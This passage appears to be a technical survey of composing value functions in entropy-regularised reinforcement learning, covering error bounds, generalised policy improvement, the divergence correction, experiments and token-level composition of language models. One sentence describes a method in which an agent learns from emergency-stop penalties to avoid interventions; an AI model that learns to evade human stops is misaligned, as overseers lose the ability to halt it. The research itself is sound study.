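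The closest published result is in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, where Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) consider any formula for combining rewards and apply the same formula to the Q-functions. They prove that the correction needed, Q_opt − Q_comp, is the optimal soft Q-function of a task whose reference policy is the composed policy. They note that for linear combinations, the reward in that task reduces to the Rényi divergence between the base policies. In the notation used here, this reward is −γE[τd(s′)]. The value gap is therefore the smallest total penalty an agent could achieve if it were penalised by τd in every state it entered and by τ times its policy's KL divergence from the composed policy.

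A bound on the regret follows in two steps. Let B(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of τd over the states that the composed policy visits after taking action a in s:

B(s,a) = γ E[ τ d(s′) + B(s′,a′) ], with a′ drawn from the composed policy

With the bonus included, the composed policy earns Q_comp. Without it, the policy earns Q_comp − B. So Q_π = Q_comp − B, and rearranging gives

(Q_comp − Q_opt) + (Q_opt − Q_π) = B

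The value gap and the regret add up to exactly B, the discounted disagreement encountered when following the composed policy. Neither can be negative, so neither can exceed B. In a later paper on transformed rewards, Adamczyk and colleagues prove a bound of a similar form, in which the limiting term is the value of the composed policy under a derived reward.

For the value gap, B is always at least as good a bound as C\*, because B averages over the composed policy's actions while C\* takes the worst one. For the regret, disagreement that the composed policy reaches k steps ahead counts once in B and at least k − 1 times in D\*. D\* can therefore be the better bound if the disagreement is only one step away, but it is worse than B from the third step on, and gets worse still as the horizon grows.

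### The fork

This example adds a forced move with no reward before the original fork, where task A gives a reward of 2 for left and task B gives a reward of 2 for right. It uses τ = 1 and no discounting.

The averaged reward is 1 on either side, so the true value of the forced move is 1.0. Its value is 1.434 in both base tasks, so the average is also 1.434 and the value gap is 0.434. The base policies choose left with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119, so the disagreement term is −log(2√(0.881 × 0.119)) = 0.434, which accounts for the whole gap.

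The regret is zero. At the fork the averaged Q-values are 1 and 1, so the composed policy chooses each branch with equal probability, which is optimal. The agent can't avoid the fork, so the bonus raises the estimate without changing any decision. The agent loses reward only from disagreement that it could have avoided.

Haarnoja and colleagues give two versions of the lemma, both valid. The one in the main text contains the full Rényi divergence, which would allow an error of up to 0.868 in the fork. The proof in their appendix gives a tighter bound of half the divergence, or 0.434, which is exactly the fork's error. Hunt and colleagues confirm the factor of one half. For rewards weighted b and 1 − b, their leading error term is τ(1 − b) times the Rényi divergence of order b, which at equal weights is τd.

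Van Niekerk and colleagues restate the lemma for a general temperature, but their formula multiplies both the divergence and C\* by τ at every step, when it should multiply only the divergence. Below τ = 1, the formula therefore gives too little weight to distant disagreement. With τ = 0.1 and two forced moves before the fork, it bounds the error at 0.186, but the actual error is 0.931.

Now suppose the agent can either enter the fork or leave by a side exit that gives a reward of 1.2 under both tasks. The exit is better, since the fork is worth only 1.0. But the composed Q-function values the fork at 1.434, so the composed policy enters it 56% of the time, compared with 45% for the optimal policy. The state where the agent makes this choice has a composed value of 1.324 and an optimal value of 1.105, and the composed policy achieves 1.082. The value gap is therefore 0.219 and the regret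 is 0.023. Their sum, 0.242, is 56% of the 0.434 overestimate at the fork.

### Do deterministic policies compose badly?

Haarnoja and colleagues conclude from their bound that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition, because the divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite unless they are identical. They argue that random policies overlap more and so compose better.

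The lemma in their paper is for a temperature of 1, which hides a factor. The error in units of reward is τd, and as the temperature falls, τ shrinks while d grows. On the fork:

| Temperature | Disagreement d | Value gap τd |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| 0.1 | 9.307 | 0.931 |
| 0.01 | 99.307 | 0.993 |
| Limit at 0 | infinite | 1 |

The limit is finite in general, not only on the fork. As τ falls, soft values become maxima, so τd tends to the average of the two base maxima minus the maximum of the averaged Q-function. There is also a ceiling that holds at every temperature. Q_comp equals Q_A plus half of Q_B − Q_A, and it also equals Q_B minus half of the same difference. Bounding V_comp from below in both ways, and averaging the results, gives

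τ d(s) ≤ ¼ ( max over a of [Q_B(s,a) − Q_A(s,a)] − min over a of [Q_B(s,a) − Q_A(s,a)] )

On the fork, the differences are −2 and 2, and a quarter of their range is 1.

With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the gap may not depend on the temperature. Suppose each Q-function falls off as −(k/2)(a − μ)² around its best action μ, and the reference policy is flat. The Boltzmann policies are then Gaussians with variance τ/k. By the formula for the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians in Hunt and colleagues' appendix, d is k(μ_A − μ_B)²/(8τ). As τ falls to zero, d goes to infinity, but τd stays at k(μ_A − μ_B)²/8.

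The claim is still partly right. On the fork, the value gap more than doubles as τ falls from 1 to 0, and the effect on behaviour can be larger. With the side exit available at τ = 0.1, the composed policy enters the fork 99.9% of the time, and the regret rises from 0.023 to 0.212. A high temperature reduces the effect of the mistake because the agent's actions depend less on its estimates. At τ = 10 the gap almost vanishes, but even an agent trained on task A alone barely prefers left.

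In other cases a lower temperature removes the error. For example, suppose a junction has three exits, and task A gives a reward of 1 for left or middle, while task B gives 1 for middle or right. The value gap in front of this junction is 0.104 at τ = 0.5, 0.068 at τ = 0.1 and 0.007 at τ = 0.01, and it goes to zero as τ does. A deterministic policy for A might always go left and one for B always go right, which makes their divergence infinite. But the averaged Q-values for left, middle and right are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so an agent that acts on them goes through the middle. This works because the Q-functions show that the middle exit is just as good for each task, which can't be seen from the two policies. The error in the limit depends on whether some action is good for both tasks, and the divergence between deterministic policies is a poor measure of that.

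### A guarantee without entropy

Although Haarnoja and colleagues offered no guarantee without the entropy term, van Niekerk and colleagues expected similar results to hold in the zero-temperature limit, and left the proof for later. The argument about the bonus provides one, with no need to take a limit. Define

δ(s) = ½ max_a Q_A(s,a) + ½ max_a Q_B(s,a) − max_a Q_comp(s,a)

which is never negative. Averaging the two ordinary Bellman equations gives

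Q_comp(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ δ(s′) + max over a′ of Q_comp(s′,a′) ]

So the averaged Q-function is again optimal for the averaged reward plus a bonus, which is now δ instead of τd. The value gap and the regret again add up to the discounted bonus accumulated under the composed policy.

The two-prize example of Laroche and colleagues, where the agent stays put forever, is a good test. Both base maxima are 1 and the averaged Q-function peaks at 0.9, so δ = 0.1. The composed policy encounters this bonus on every step, and at γ = 0.9 the discounted sum is 0.9. For the action of staying, the value gap and the regret are both 0.45, which together match that sum, as they should. The corresponding D\* is 8.1, in a task where the agent can earn at most 0.5.

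A bound is therefore possible without entropy regularisation, which can make the error smaller or larger. Like the original theorem, this guarantee assumes exact base Q-functions.

### Pushing a cylinder

Haarnoja and colleagues tested composition on a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder around a table. They trained four base policies, three to push it to a vertical line (left, middle or right) and one to push it to a horizontal line at the bottom. Each line fixes one coordinate of the cylinder's position and leaves the other free. The composite tasks were to push the cylinder to each of the three points where a vertical line crosses the horizontal one.

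They compared three learning algorithms. Soft Q-learning learns a soft Q-function and a random policy. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns an ordinary Q-function and a deterministic policy. Normalized advantage functions (NAF) also uses the ordinary objective, but restricts the Q-function to be quadratic in the action, so its maximum has a simple formula. They also trained a policy directly on each composite task. The table gives the final distance between the cylinder and its goal, in units where neighbouring vertical lines are 1 apart.

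| Goal | Policy | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Direct | 0.11 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| | Composed | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.00 |
| Bottom middle | Direct | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.08 |
| | Composed | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Bottom right | Direct | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| | Composed | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.21 |

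The composed policy came closer to the goal in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. Many of the differences are smaller than the spread, so the safest reading is that composing was about as good as training directly. A perfectly trained direct policy could not do worse than a composed one on the reward it was trained for, so where the direct policy did worse, it was probably not trained perfectly.

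Composition did need some computation, because with continuous actions an agent can't look up the best action in a table. Soft Q-learning and DDPG each needed a new policy network trained on the combined Q-function. This training used only data from the base tasks and took almost no time compared with learning a task from scratch. Learning the composite task's Q-function by soft Q-learning from the same data failed to converge in a reasonable time.

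DDPG's composed policies missed by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.12 for soft Q-learning. This is surprising because DDPG's policies are deterministic, so they should have composed badly by the argument about infinite divergence. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly cover DDPG, but they take the result as a sign that composition works on simple practical problems.

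It also limits what the experiment can show about the theorem. The paper does not report C\* or D\* for these tasks, and an algorithm the theorem doesn't cover did about as well as the one it does. The more likely explanation for both successes is that the tasks were compatible. A policy for the left-hand line can leave the cylinder at any height, so some pushes serve both goals, as the middle exit does at the three-way junction.

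Random policies may also help by producing better data. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus encourages a policy to cover every position along its line, whereas a deterministic policy settles on an arbitrary one. An agent that has seen more of the table should have more accurate Q-values near the crossing point. However, their composed policy found the crossing even though one of the soft base policies never brought the cylinder near it.

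NAF had both the best and the worst composed results, 0.02 and 0.43. Haarnoja and colleagues blame its single-peaked policies, which cannot represent several good actions at once. A quadratic Q-function has the same limitation, because it must have a single peak even when a range of pushes would work.

### Stacking blocks past an obstacle

The second experiment used a Sawyer robot arm with seven joints. One base policy had learned to press a Lego block onto another, and a second had learned to avoid a fixed tower of blocks. The researchers then put the tower in the way of the stacking task and ran each policy ten times.

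| Policy | Successful stacks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 0% | Brought the block close but never attached it |
| Stacking | 30% | Hit the obstacle every time |
| Combined | 100% | Avoided the obstacle and stacked the block |

The difference between three successes and ten is probably not due to chance, although ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. All the trials used the same obstacle and the same pair of policies.

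The design of the base tasks made success more likely because the avoidance policy's reward also encouraged moving towards the target block, leaving out only the term for attaching it. Both policies therefore headed for the same place. They differed mainly near the obstacle, which the stacking policy was not trained to avoid, and in the final insertion, which the avoidance policy was not trained to complete. Where one policy's Q-values are nearly equal across actions and the other's strongly favour some actions, the disagreement term is small and the average favours those same actions. A policy trained only to stay away from the obstacle might have conflicted with the stacking policy for much of the route.

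### "Blue and Square"

Van Niekerk and colleagues used the same video game as for "Purple or Blue". They averaged the Q-networks for Blue and Square (collect any of the three squares) and used the result to collect the blue square. The temperature was zero, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Over 50,000 episodes, they compared the returns with those of the optimal policies for the blue square and for "Blue or Square".

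They describe the result as a good approximation to the optimal policy, but the averaged value function had visible local optima, and the agent's behaviour near beige squares was "suboptimal, but sensible". The Square network assigns a beige square the value of a full prize and the Blue network assigns it nothing, so the average still gives it half a prize.

To see how this affects the agent's choices, suppose the agent stands in a corridor with a beige square one step to its left and the blue square five steps to its right. No other objects are nearby, and an object n steps away is worth 1 − 0.1n.

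| Move | Q for Square | Q for Blue | Average | True value for the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A step to the left is 0.2 better for Square and a step to the right is 0.2 better for Blue, so the two steps tie in the average. The tie persists until the agent is halfway to the blue square, so until then the averaged Q-function doesn't favour moving towards the only object that satisfies both tasks. From the halfway point on, the blue square is the nearest target for both tasks, and the average favours moving towards it.

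## What happens when the tasks conflict, and can the error be corrected?

The averaged Q-function does most harm when it leads an agent to pass up a good compromise, such as the side exit worth 1.2 under both tasks, for a fork worth only 1.0. As τ falls from 1 to 0.1 in that example, the overestimate of the fork roughly doubles, but the regret grows ninefold, from 0.023 to 0.212. The agent loses 0.2 each time it chooses the fork over the exit. At τ = 1, even the optimal policy enters the fork nearly half the time, so the error raises that probability by only 11 percentage points, which adds about 0.02 to the regret. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy enters the fork only 12% of the time, while the composed policy almost always does. This increase of 88 points adds 0.176 to the regret, and the additional KL penalty for choosing the fork almost every time adds the other 0.036.

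### An optimistic rule and a pessimistic one

Hunt and colleagues compared averaging with generalised policy improvement (GPI), an older technique from ordinary reinforcement learning. Under GPI, the agent computes the value of each action under each base policy on the new task, then takes the action with the highest value. Since the Q-function of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, the agent can store a vector of successor features for each base policy, with one entry for the policy's expected return on each base task. The sum of these entries, weighted by the new task's weights, is the policy's value on the new task. To learn the vectors, the agent must record the rewards of all the base tasks at every step, including those it isn't currently practising.

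Hunt and colleagues extended GPI to the entropy-regularised setting. Let Q_1, …, Q_n be the soft Q-functions of n policies on the new task, and define

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) exp( max_k Q_k(s,a) / τ )

Their theorem is that Q_π(s,a) ≥ max_k Q_k(s,a) for every state and action, so the new policy is at least as good as every policy it came from. The proof uses π's definition as the Boltzmann policy of max_k Q_k. When max_k Q_k gives the values of the next action, choosing that action with π_k instead of π lowers the entropy-regularised value by τ KL(π_k‖π), which is never negative. Applying π's Bellman equation to the maximum therefore cannot lower it. Repeated applications cannot lower it either, and they converge to Q_π.

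No policy can beat the optimum, so for averaged rewards the two rules bracket the true value:

max_k Q_k(s,a) ≤ Q_opt(s,a) ≤ Q_comp(s,a)

At τ = 1, the three numbers for entering the fork are 0.672, 1.0 and 1.434. The lowest is the value of following A's policy, which incurs a KL penalty of 0.328 for favouring the left branch even though both branches are worth 1 on the composite task. With the side exit available, GPI enters the fork 37% of the time and has a regret of 0.013, a little over half that of averaging. At τ = 0.1, its regret is 0.002.

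Liu and Ahmad (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition*, explain the two errors in similar terms. Averaging-type rules assume that the agent can accomplish all the subtasks at once, whereas GPI assumes that it can accomplish only one. However, their ranking of the rules also wrongly places the average of the base policies' values on the new task above the true value. None of those values can exceed the optimum, so their average can't either.

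GPI does badly in places where averaging does well. The table gives the value of entering each of three places at zero temperature. The first is the fork. The second is the three-way junction from the previous section, where A gives 1 for left or middle and B gives 1 for middle or right. The third is a room with three prizes: one worth 1.5 under A only, one worth 1.5 under B only, and one worth 1.2 under both.

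| Place | Averaged value | GPI value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-way junction | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Room with three prizes | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

If the agent must choose between the fork and a guaranteed 1.2, averaging wrongly sends it into the fork, but GPI does not. If the choice is between the three-way junction and a guaranteed 0.9, GPI wrongly steers the agent away from the junction. A's policy there splits evenly between left and middle, so GPI's estimate doesn't account for the option of always going through the middle. If the agent must choose between the fork and the room, both rules send it to the fork, where it earns 1.0 instead of 1.2. Averaging overvalues the fork by more than it overvalues the room, and GPI undervalues the room because neither base policy would take the shared prize.

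### The divergence correction

Hunt and colleagues' remedy is to calculate the averaging error and subtract it. Their theorem covers any weighting of two tasks, r_b = b r_i + (1−b) r_j, with b between 0 and 1. Define C_b as the solution of

C_b(s,a) = −τγ E[ log Σ_a′ π_i(a′|s′)^b π_j(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C_b(s′,a′)/τ) ]

The optimal soft Q-function of the new task is then exactly

Q\*_b(s,a) = b Q_i(s,a) + (1−b) Q_j(s,a) − C_b(s,a)

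The theorem allows random dynamics, discounting and rewards that differ at every step. To derive it, substitute the second line into the new task's soft Bellman equation and replace each base Q-function with V + τ log(π/π0). The reference policy cancels, and the soft value of the next state becomes

b V_i(s′) + (1−b) V_j(s′) + τ log Σ_a′ π_i^b π_j^(1−b) exp(−C_b(s′,a′)/τ)

The weighted average of the two base Bellman equations accounts for everything except the last term, so C_b must account for that.

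Haarnoja and colleagues' bound C\* comes from nearly the same recursion as the one Hunt and colleagues use. With b = ½ and no disagreement after the next state, both recursions give γE[τd(s′)], the disagreement term from the previous section. They differ at the step before. Haarnoja and colleagues replace the future error with its largest value over actions to take it outside the logarithm, which turns an equality into a bound. Hunt and colleagues leave it inside, where the sum gives less weight to actions that lead to more disagreement.

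To see the difference, put a forced move before the choice between the fork and the side exit, with τ = 1. Both base policies enter the fork with probability 0.558, so they disagree only once they are inside it. C\* follows the worst action and allows an error of 0.434. The correction is

−log( 0.558 × exp(−0.434) + 0.442 ) = 0.219

which is exactly the value gap. Subtracting it from the averaged value of 1.324 leaves the true value, 1.105.

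### What the correction costs

The averaged Q-function needs no learning beyond the base tasks, but the agent must learn C_b much as it learns a Q-function, because C_b is the solution of a recursion over the whole environment. Hunt and colleagues train a neural network C(s,a,b) on stored transitions from the base tasks, drawing a new b at random for each update so that one network covers all weightings of a pair of tasks. The identity holds only for the exact C_b. If the network underestimates C_b, the corrected Q-function is still too high.

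Each pair of base tasks needs its own correction, so ten tasks need 45 corrections. Hunt and colleagues also prove a version for any number of tasks, in which the recursion multiplies all the base policies together, each raised to the power of its weight. A network that learns this general correction has to cover every combination of weights. They expect the general correction to be much harder to estimate, and suggest that GPI may be more practical for composing many policies.

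Their comparison also includes a more direct alternative, a single Q-network Q(s,a,b) that is conditioned on the task weights b and learns the new tasks' values from the base tasks' data.

| Method | Learned in addition to the base Q-functions | Needs all base rewards at every step | Optimal in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Nothing | No | No |
| GPI | Successor features for each policy | Yes | No |
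| Divergence correction | C(s,a,b) for each pair | No | Yes |
| Conditioned Q-function | Q(s,a,b) | Yes | Yes |

A cheaper version learns the correction only at b = ½ and estimates the rest as

C_b ≈ 4b(1−b) C_½

If the base policies are Gaussians with the same variance, the single-state disagreement scales in exactly this way. Extending this to many steps also assumes that the correction doesn't depend on the action. Hunt and colleagues describe both assumptions as unjustified in general. In the fork example, with a weight of ¼ on task A, the approximation is close at τ = 1, where the exact correction for entering the fork is 0.314 and the approximate correction is 0.325. It fails at τ = 0.1, where the exact correction is 0.500 and the approximate correction is 0.698. This makes the fork's approximate value 1.233, below its true value of 1.431.

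To limit such overcorrection, Hunt and colleagues use the GPI value whenever it is higher than the corrected one. This removes the error in the last example. B's policy goes right almost every time, which is nearly optimal when B has three-quarters of the weight, so the GPI value is also 1.431. But the agent must also learn successor features, which requires recording all the base rewards.

### Experiments on conflicting tasks

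Hunt and colleagues first used an 8×8 grid in which the agent moves diagonally, with equal weights on the two tasks. They chose three pairs of tasks to separate the methods:

- **Left and right** are incompatible. GPI did well, because committing to either side is close to optimal. The averaged policy failed to commit to a direction.
- **Left and up** are compatible. Averaging did well, while GPI did not consistently head for the corner that satisfies both.
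- In the **"tricky"** pair, each task has its own reward of 1 near the bottom-left corner, in places that do not overlap, and both tasks give 0.75 in the top-right corner. The best plan is to go to the top right, but both base policies favour the bottom left, and averaging and GPI both performed poorly.

The divergence correction produced optimal policies for all three pairs. The theorem predicts this, since a grid is small enough to calculate the correction accurately.

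The harder tests used the tricky design with continuous actions and neural networks on four bodies: a point mass, a planar arm with five joints, a jumping ball, and a four-legged "ant" with eight joints. Each of the two tasks had its own target worth 1, and a third target was worth 0.75 under both tasks. All methods used the same base policies and data.

| Body | Averaging | GPI | Divergence correction | Conditioned Q-function |
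|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Poor | Worse than the two on the right | Reached the shared target | Reached the shared target |
| Five-joint arm | Mostly reached single-task targets | Mostly reached single-task targets | Reached the shared target, highest returns | Reached the shared target |
| Jumping ball | Failed | Largely succeeded | Largely succeeded | Largely succeeded |
| Ant | Failed | Almost always reached the shared target | Almost always reached the shared target | Failed |

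Only the correction succeeded on all four bodies. In a further test, the ant had two incompatible targets with no compromise between them. The correction matched GPI and did slightly better than the conditioned Q-function, while the averaged policy often stopped between the targets. The version of the correction that needs less computation nearly matched the full one on every body except the point mass, where it needed the GPI value as a lower bound.

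These results come from three to five training runs per body, and the researchers had to tune the temperature and discount for each one. When the temperature was too low, the base policies often found only one solution and all the methods behaved alike. When it was too high, the policies were too random to perform well. GPI's results also depended noticeably on the temperature.

The agents also had help with exploration. For the arm and the jumping ball, Hunt and colleagues trained an additional policy to reach the shared target and used it to collect data. No method could use that policy directly, but the data included visits to the target because the researchers already knew where it was. Without such visits, a network has little basis for estimating how much the base policies disagree on the way there.

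### Corrections for other rewards

The divergence correction is a special case of the one that Adamczyk and colleagues derived in 2022 for any function that combines rewards, including the minimum and maximum. For a weighted average, their correction, K = Q_opt − Q_comp, equals −C_b. Adamczyk and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that you can also bound K without learning it, because K is itself an optimal value function.

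The theorem has a simple form for a single base task whose reward changes by κ. The old Q-function then takes the place of Q_comp, and the correction satisfies

K(s,a) = κ(s,a) + γ E[ τ log Σ_a′ π_old(a′|s′) exp(K(s′,a′)/τ) ]

Suppose an agent has solved task A with the side exit at τ = 1, and the exit's reward rises from 1.2 to 1.5. K is 0.3 for the exit and 0 for the fork, and the agent currently takes the exit with probability 0.442. The value of the choice rises by log(0.558 + 0.442 × exp(0.3)) = 0.144, from 1.324 to 1.467. Solving the changed task from scratch gives the same value. A similar correction handles a change in the dynamics, such as a floor that becomes slippery.

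Adamczyk and colleagues tested learned corrections in a spiral maze with known dynamics and rewards, where the base tasks were to reach the left wall and to reach the bottom wall. For the task "left or bottom", they compared learning the correction K with learning the new Q-function directly, using 25 random starting points for each, and K converged much faster. The uncorrected maximum was already close to optimal in this maze, so only a small correction was needed.

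The equation for K contains the old policy but not the old reward or Q-function. Residual Q-learning, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, can therefore customise a policy whose original reward is unknown. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an agent that has a policy optimal for some unknown reward r and must optimise ωr + r_R, where r_R is an added reward and ω is a weight. The old policy may come from imitating human demonstrations. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies the method to emergency stops. The agent runs its current policy until someone or something stops it, records a penalty of 1 for the stop, and learns a residual Q-function from those penalties. It then repeats this with the updated policy.

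An alternative to averaging is to repair GPI. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) does this in ordinary reinforcement learning, without the entropy term. The agent learns a "meta-policy" that chooses new task weights in every state and passes them to GPI. Plain GPI picks the fork over the room with three prizes. A meta-policy can first put negative weights on both tasks, which ranks the room above the fork, and then switch to positive weights inside the room to take the shared prize. Alegre and colleagues prove that their method finds a set of base policies and a meta-policy that together solve every weighted sum of the base rewards optimally. This set can be smaller than one containing an optimal policy for every weighting, whose size often grows exponentially with the number of base rewards.

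### Correcting by sampling instead of learning

Language models offer a way to correct the error without learning anything. Developers can fine-tune one copy of a model for accuracy and another for brevity, then multiply their probabilities to get a model that balances the two. If both copies are optimal for their own rewards and share a reference model and temperature, the correct product multiplies the probabilities of complete responses. Decoders usually multiply the probabilities of each next token (a word or part of a word) instead, and rescale them to sum to one. *PoEM* (2026) does this and acknowledges that it is an approximation.

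*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows that the missing factor is a finite-length counterpart of Hunt and colleagues' correction. In the paper's example, two policies both choose a first token of 0 with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, they also agree on the second token, so the sum of the square roots of their multiplied probabilities is 1. After 1, each policy puts 90% of its probability on a different token, and the sum is 0.6. The correct weights for the two first tokens are therefore 3/8 × 1 and 5/8 × 0.6, which are equal. The token-by-token decoder still chooses 1 with probability 5/8 because, like the averaged Q-function at the fork, it doesn't account for the disagreement that follows.

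The correction generates several complete responses with the ordinary decoder and records the disagreement along each one. It starts with the first response and considers the others in turn. It always switches to a response with less accumulated disagreement than the current one, and sometimes switches to one with more. In the example, using a second response lowers the probability of choosing 1 from 0.625 to 0.531, against a target of 0.5.

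Kurennoy and colleagues tested the correction on school mathematics problems, using versions of a small Gemma 4 model specialised for accuracy and for brevity. With three responses per question, accuracy was 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected decoder, and answers were 11 to 26 tokens shorter. Generating the three responses in parallel increased the waiting time by 16% to 20%. In a second test, on helpfulness and harmlessness, the corrected responses scored higher on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness, and the weighted score fell for two of the three weightings. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns the reward minus the KL penalty and assumes that each specialised model is optimal.

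Long responses are harder to correct, because the method can only choose among the responses it has generated. For a text made of independent copies of the two-token example, Kurennoy and colleagues show that the number of responses needed grows exponentially with the number of copies. By their formula, the method needs roughly 25 responses for 100 copies and about ten million for 500.

### Is a learned correction still composition?

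Hunt and colleagues prove their correction theorem by starting from the averaged Q-function and repeatedly applying the new task's soft Bellman equation. After every update, the estimate equals the average minus the current estimate of C_b. Adamczyk and colleagues' proof of their correction theorem has the same structure. So with a table of values, learning the correction from zero involves the same computation at every update as solving the new task with the composed Q-function as the starting guess. The faster convergence in the spiral maze therefore comes from the starting guess, which ordinary soft Q-learning could use too.

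This equivalence does not hold for neural networks, because a network trained on the correction represents a different function from a conditioned Q-function. Where the base policies agree from some point onwards, C_b is zero, while a conditioned Q-function must still represent the full value of every action. This may be why the conditioned Q-function failed on the ant. But the advantage of learning the correction is greatest for compatible tasks, which need little correction.

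*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes direct methods, which learn a Q-function that takes the reward as an input, from compositional methods, which learn something else and use it to reconstruct the Q-function. The conditioned Q-function is direct, and GPI with successor features is compositional. The divergence correction has features of both, because it reconstructs the Q-function by subtracting a function that takes the new task's weight as an input.

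The correction mainly saves experience. Its recursion contains no rewards, so the agent can learn the correction from the base policies and stored transitions before anyone has specified the new weights. This is worthwhile if the agent needs many different weightings of the same pair of tasks, because one network works for all of them. For a single new task, the agent might as well run soft Q-learning on the stored data, starting from the average. Either approach may be slow. Haarnoja and colleagues found that soft Q-learning on their base tasks' data failed to converge in a reasonable time.

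## What can be guaranteed for "not A", and for minimum and maximum with general rewards?

The exact rule for "A or B" needs deterministic dynamics and rewards that differ only at the end of an episode. Without these conditions, an agent can still know on which side of the true value its composed Q-function lies. In their 2023 paper, Adamczyk and colleagues list three bounds that hold for any dynamics, rewards and temperature:

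- For "A or B" with the reward max(r_A, r_B), Q_opt ≥ max(Q_A, Q_B).
- For "A and B" with the reward min(r_A, r_B), Q_opt ≤ min(Q_A, Q_B).
- For "not A" with the reward −r_A, Q_opt ≥ −Q_A.

The first two bounds follow from monotonicity. The reward max(r_A, r_B) is never less than r_A, so every policy's return is at least as high as on task A, with the same KL penalty. The optimal value is therefore at least Q_A, and by the same argument at least Q_B. Similarly, the optimal value for the minimum is at most Q_A and at most Q_B.

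The third bound follows from the value of the reference policy π0, which incurs no KL penalty. If π0 earns x on task A, it earns −x on "not A". Since x is at most Q_A, −x is at least −Q_A. The optimal policy for "not A" does at least as well as π0, so its value is also at least −Q_A.

None of these bounds limits the size of the error. Suppose the earlier route, which gives a reward of 1 on odd steps under A and on even steps under B, goes on forever with γ = 0.99. It is worth about 50 under each task, so the composed values for "or" and "and" are both about 50. The true values are 100 for "or" and 0 for "and".

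Adamczyk and colleagues measured the error in small mazes where moves could slip in the wrong direction, and found it was smallest when slips were rare. But the composed policy was closest to the optimal one when slips were very common, because the choice of action then has so little effect that both policies stay near π0. They also averaged pairs of tasks with randomly placed rewards in empty grids. The averaged Q-function was a good approximation when few states had rewards and a poor one at a certain higher density.

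### Conditions for other ways of combining rewards

Let F be the function that combines the base rewards, so that the composed Q-function is Q_comp = F(Q_A, Q_B). Adamczyk and colleagues prove that Q_comp never exceeds Q_opt if F meets four conditions, where x and y are lists with one number for each base task:

1. F(x + y) ≤ F(x) + F(y).
2. F(γx) ≤ γF(x).
3. F is convex, so F of an average is at most the average of F.
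4. F(V_A, V_B) is at most the soft value of Q_comp, in every state.

Each condition moves F past one part of the soft Bellman equation. By definition, Q_comp = F(r + γE[V(s′)]), where r and V are the lists of base rewards and soft values. Condition 1 separates the reward from the future, condition 2 takes out the discount, condition 3 takes out the average over next states, and condition 4 replaces F(V) with V_comp. The result is

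Q_comp(s,a) ≤ F(r(s,a)) + γ E[V_comp(s′)]

The right-hand side is the result of applying the composite task's Bellman equation once to Q_comp. Applying the equation therefore never lowers the estimate, and repeated applications converge to Q_opt. If all four conditions hold in reverse, with "concave" in place of "convex", Q_comp is never below Q_opt. Condition 3 matters only if the dynamics are random.

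The maximum and negation meet the four conditions, and the minimum and the average meet the reversed ones. The paper states condition 1 for each argument separately. The maximum and minimum fail that version for some rewards, but the proof only needs the condition to hold for all arguments together. The paper's supplement also states condition 4 the wrong way round for both functions. The monotonicity argument avoids both problems.

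The paper's bounds for scaling a reward are also reversed. For a factor k between 0 and 1, kQ is an upper bound, not the lower bound listed. For example, halving the rewards of task A on the fork at τ = 1 gives a value of log((e + 1)/2) = 0.620, which is less than half of the original 1.434.

If the first three of Adamczyk and colleagues' conditions hold for all real numbers, a function of a single reward must be a straight line on each side of zero, like −r, |r| or max(r, 0). This excludes squaring a reward or capping it at 1, although they describe the conditions as "not very restrictive". The weighted log-sum-exp fails only condition 1, which isn't needed if the tasks' rewards differ only at the end. For such tasks, the log-sum-exp never overestimates, even with random dynamics and discounting.

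### Bounds on the other side, and on the regret

To limit the error on the other side, Adamczyk and colleagues use the Bellman residual

δ(s,a) = F(r(s,a)) + γ E[V_comp(s′)] − Q_comp(s,a)

which is never negative under the four conditions and never positive under the reversed ones. Let C be the optimal value function of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the size of δ:

C(s,a) = |δ(s,a)| + γ E[ max over a′ of C(s′,a′) ]

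Q_opt lies between Q_comp and Q_comp + C under the four conditions, and between Q_comp − C and Q_comp under the reversed ones. For the average, |δ| equals γE[τd(s′)], so C is the C\* of Haarnoja and colleagues. Finding C takes about as much work as solving a new task, but C never exceeds the largest |δ| divided by 1 − γ.

They also bound the regret by a quantity D. Under the reversed conditions, D adds up C along the path of the composed policy, as in Haarnoja and colleagues' theorem. Under the four conditions, the amount it adds at each step is

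γ E[ max over b of (Q_comp(s′,b) + C(s′,b)) − V_comp(s′) ]

This is usually positive even when the composed Q-function is exact, because V_comp is a soft maximum, which is generally below the largest Q-value.

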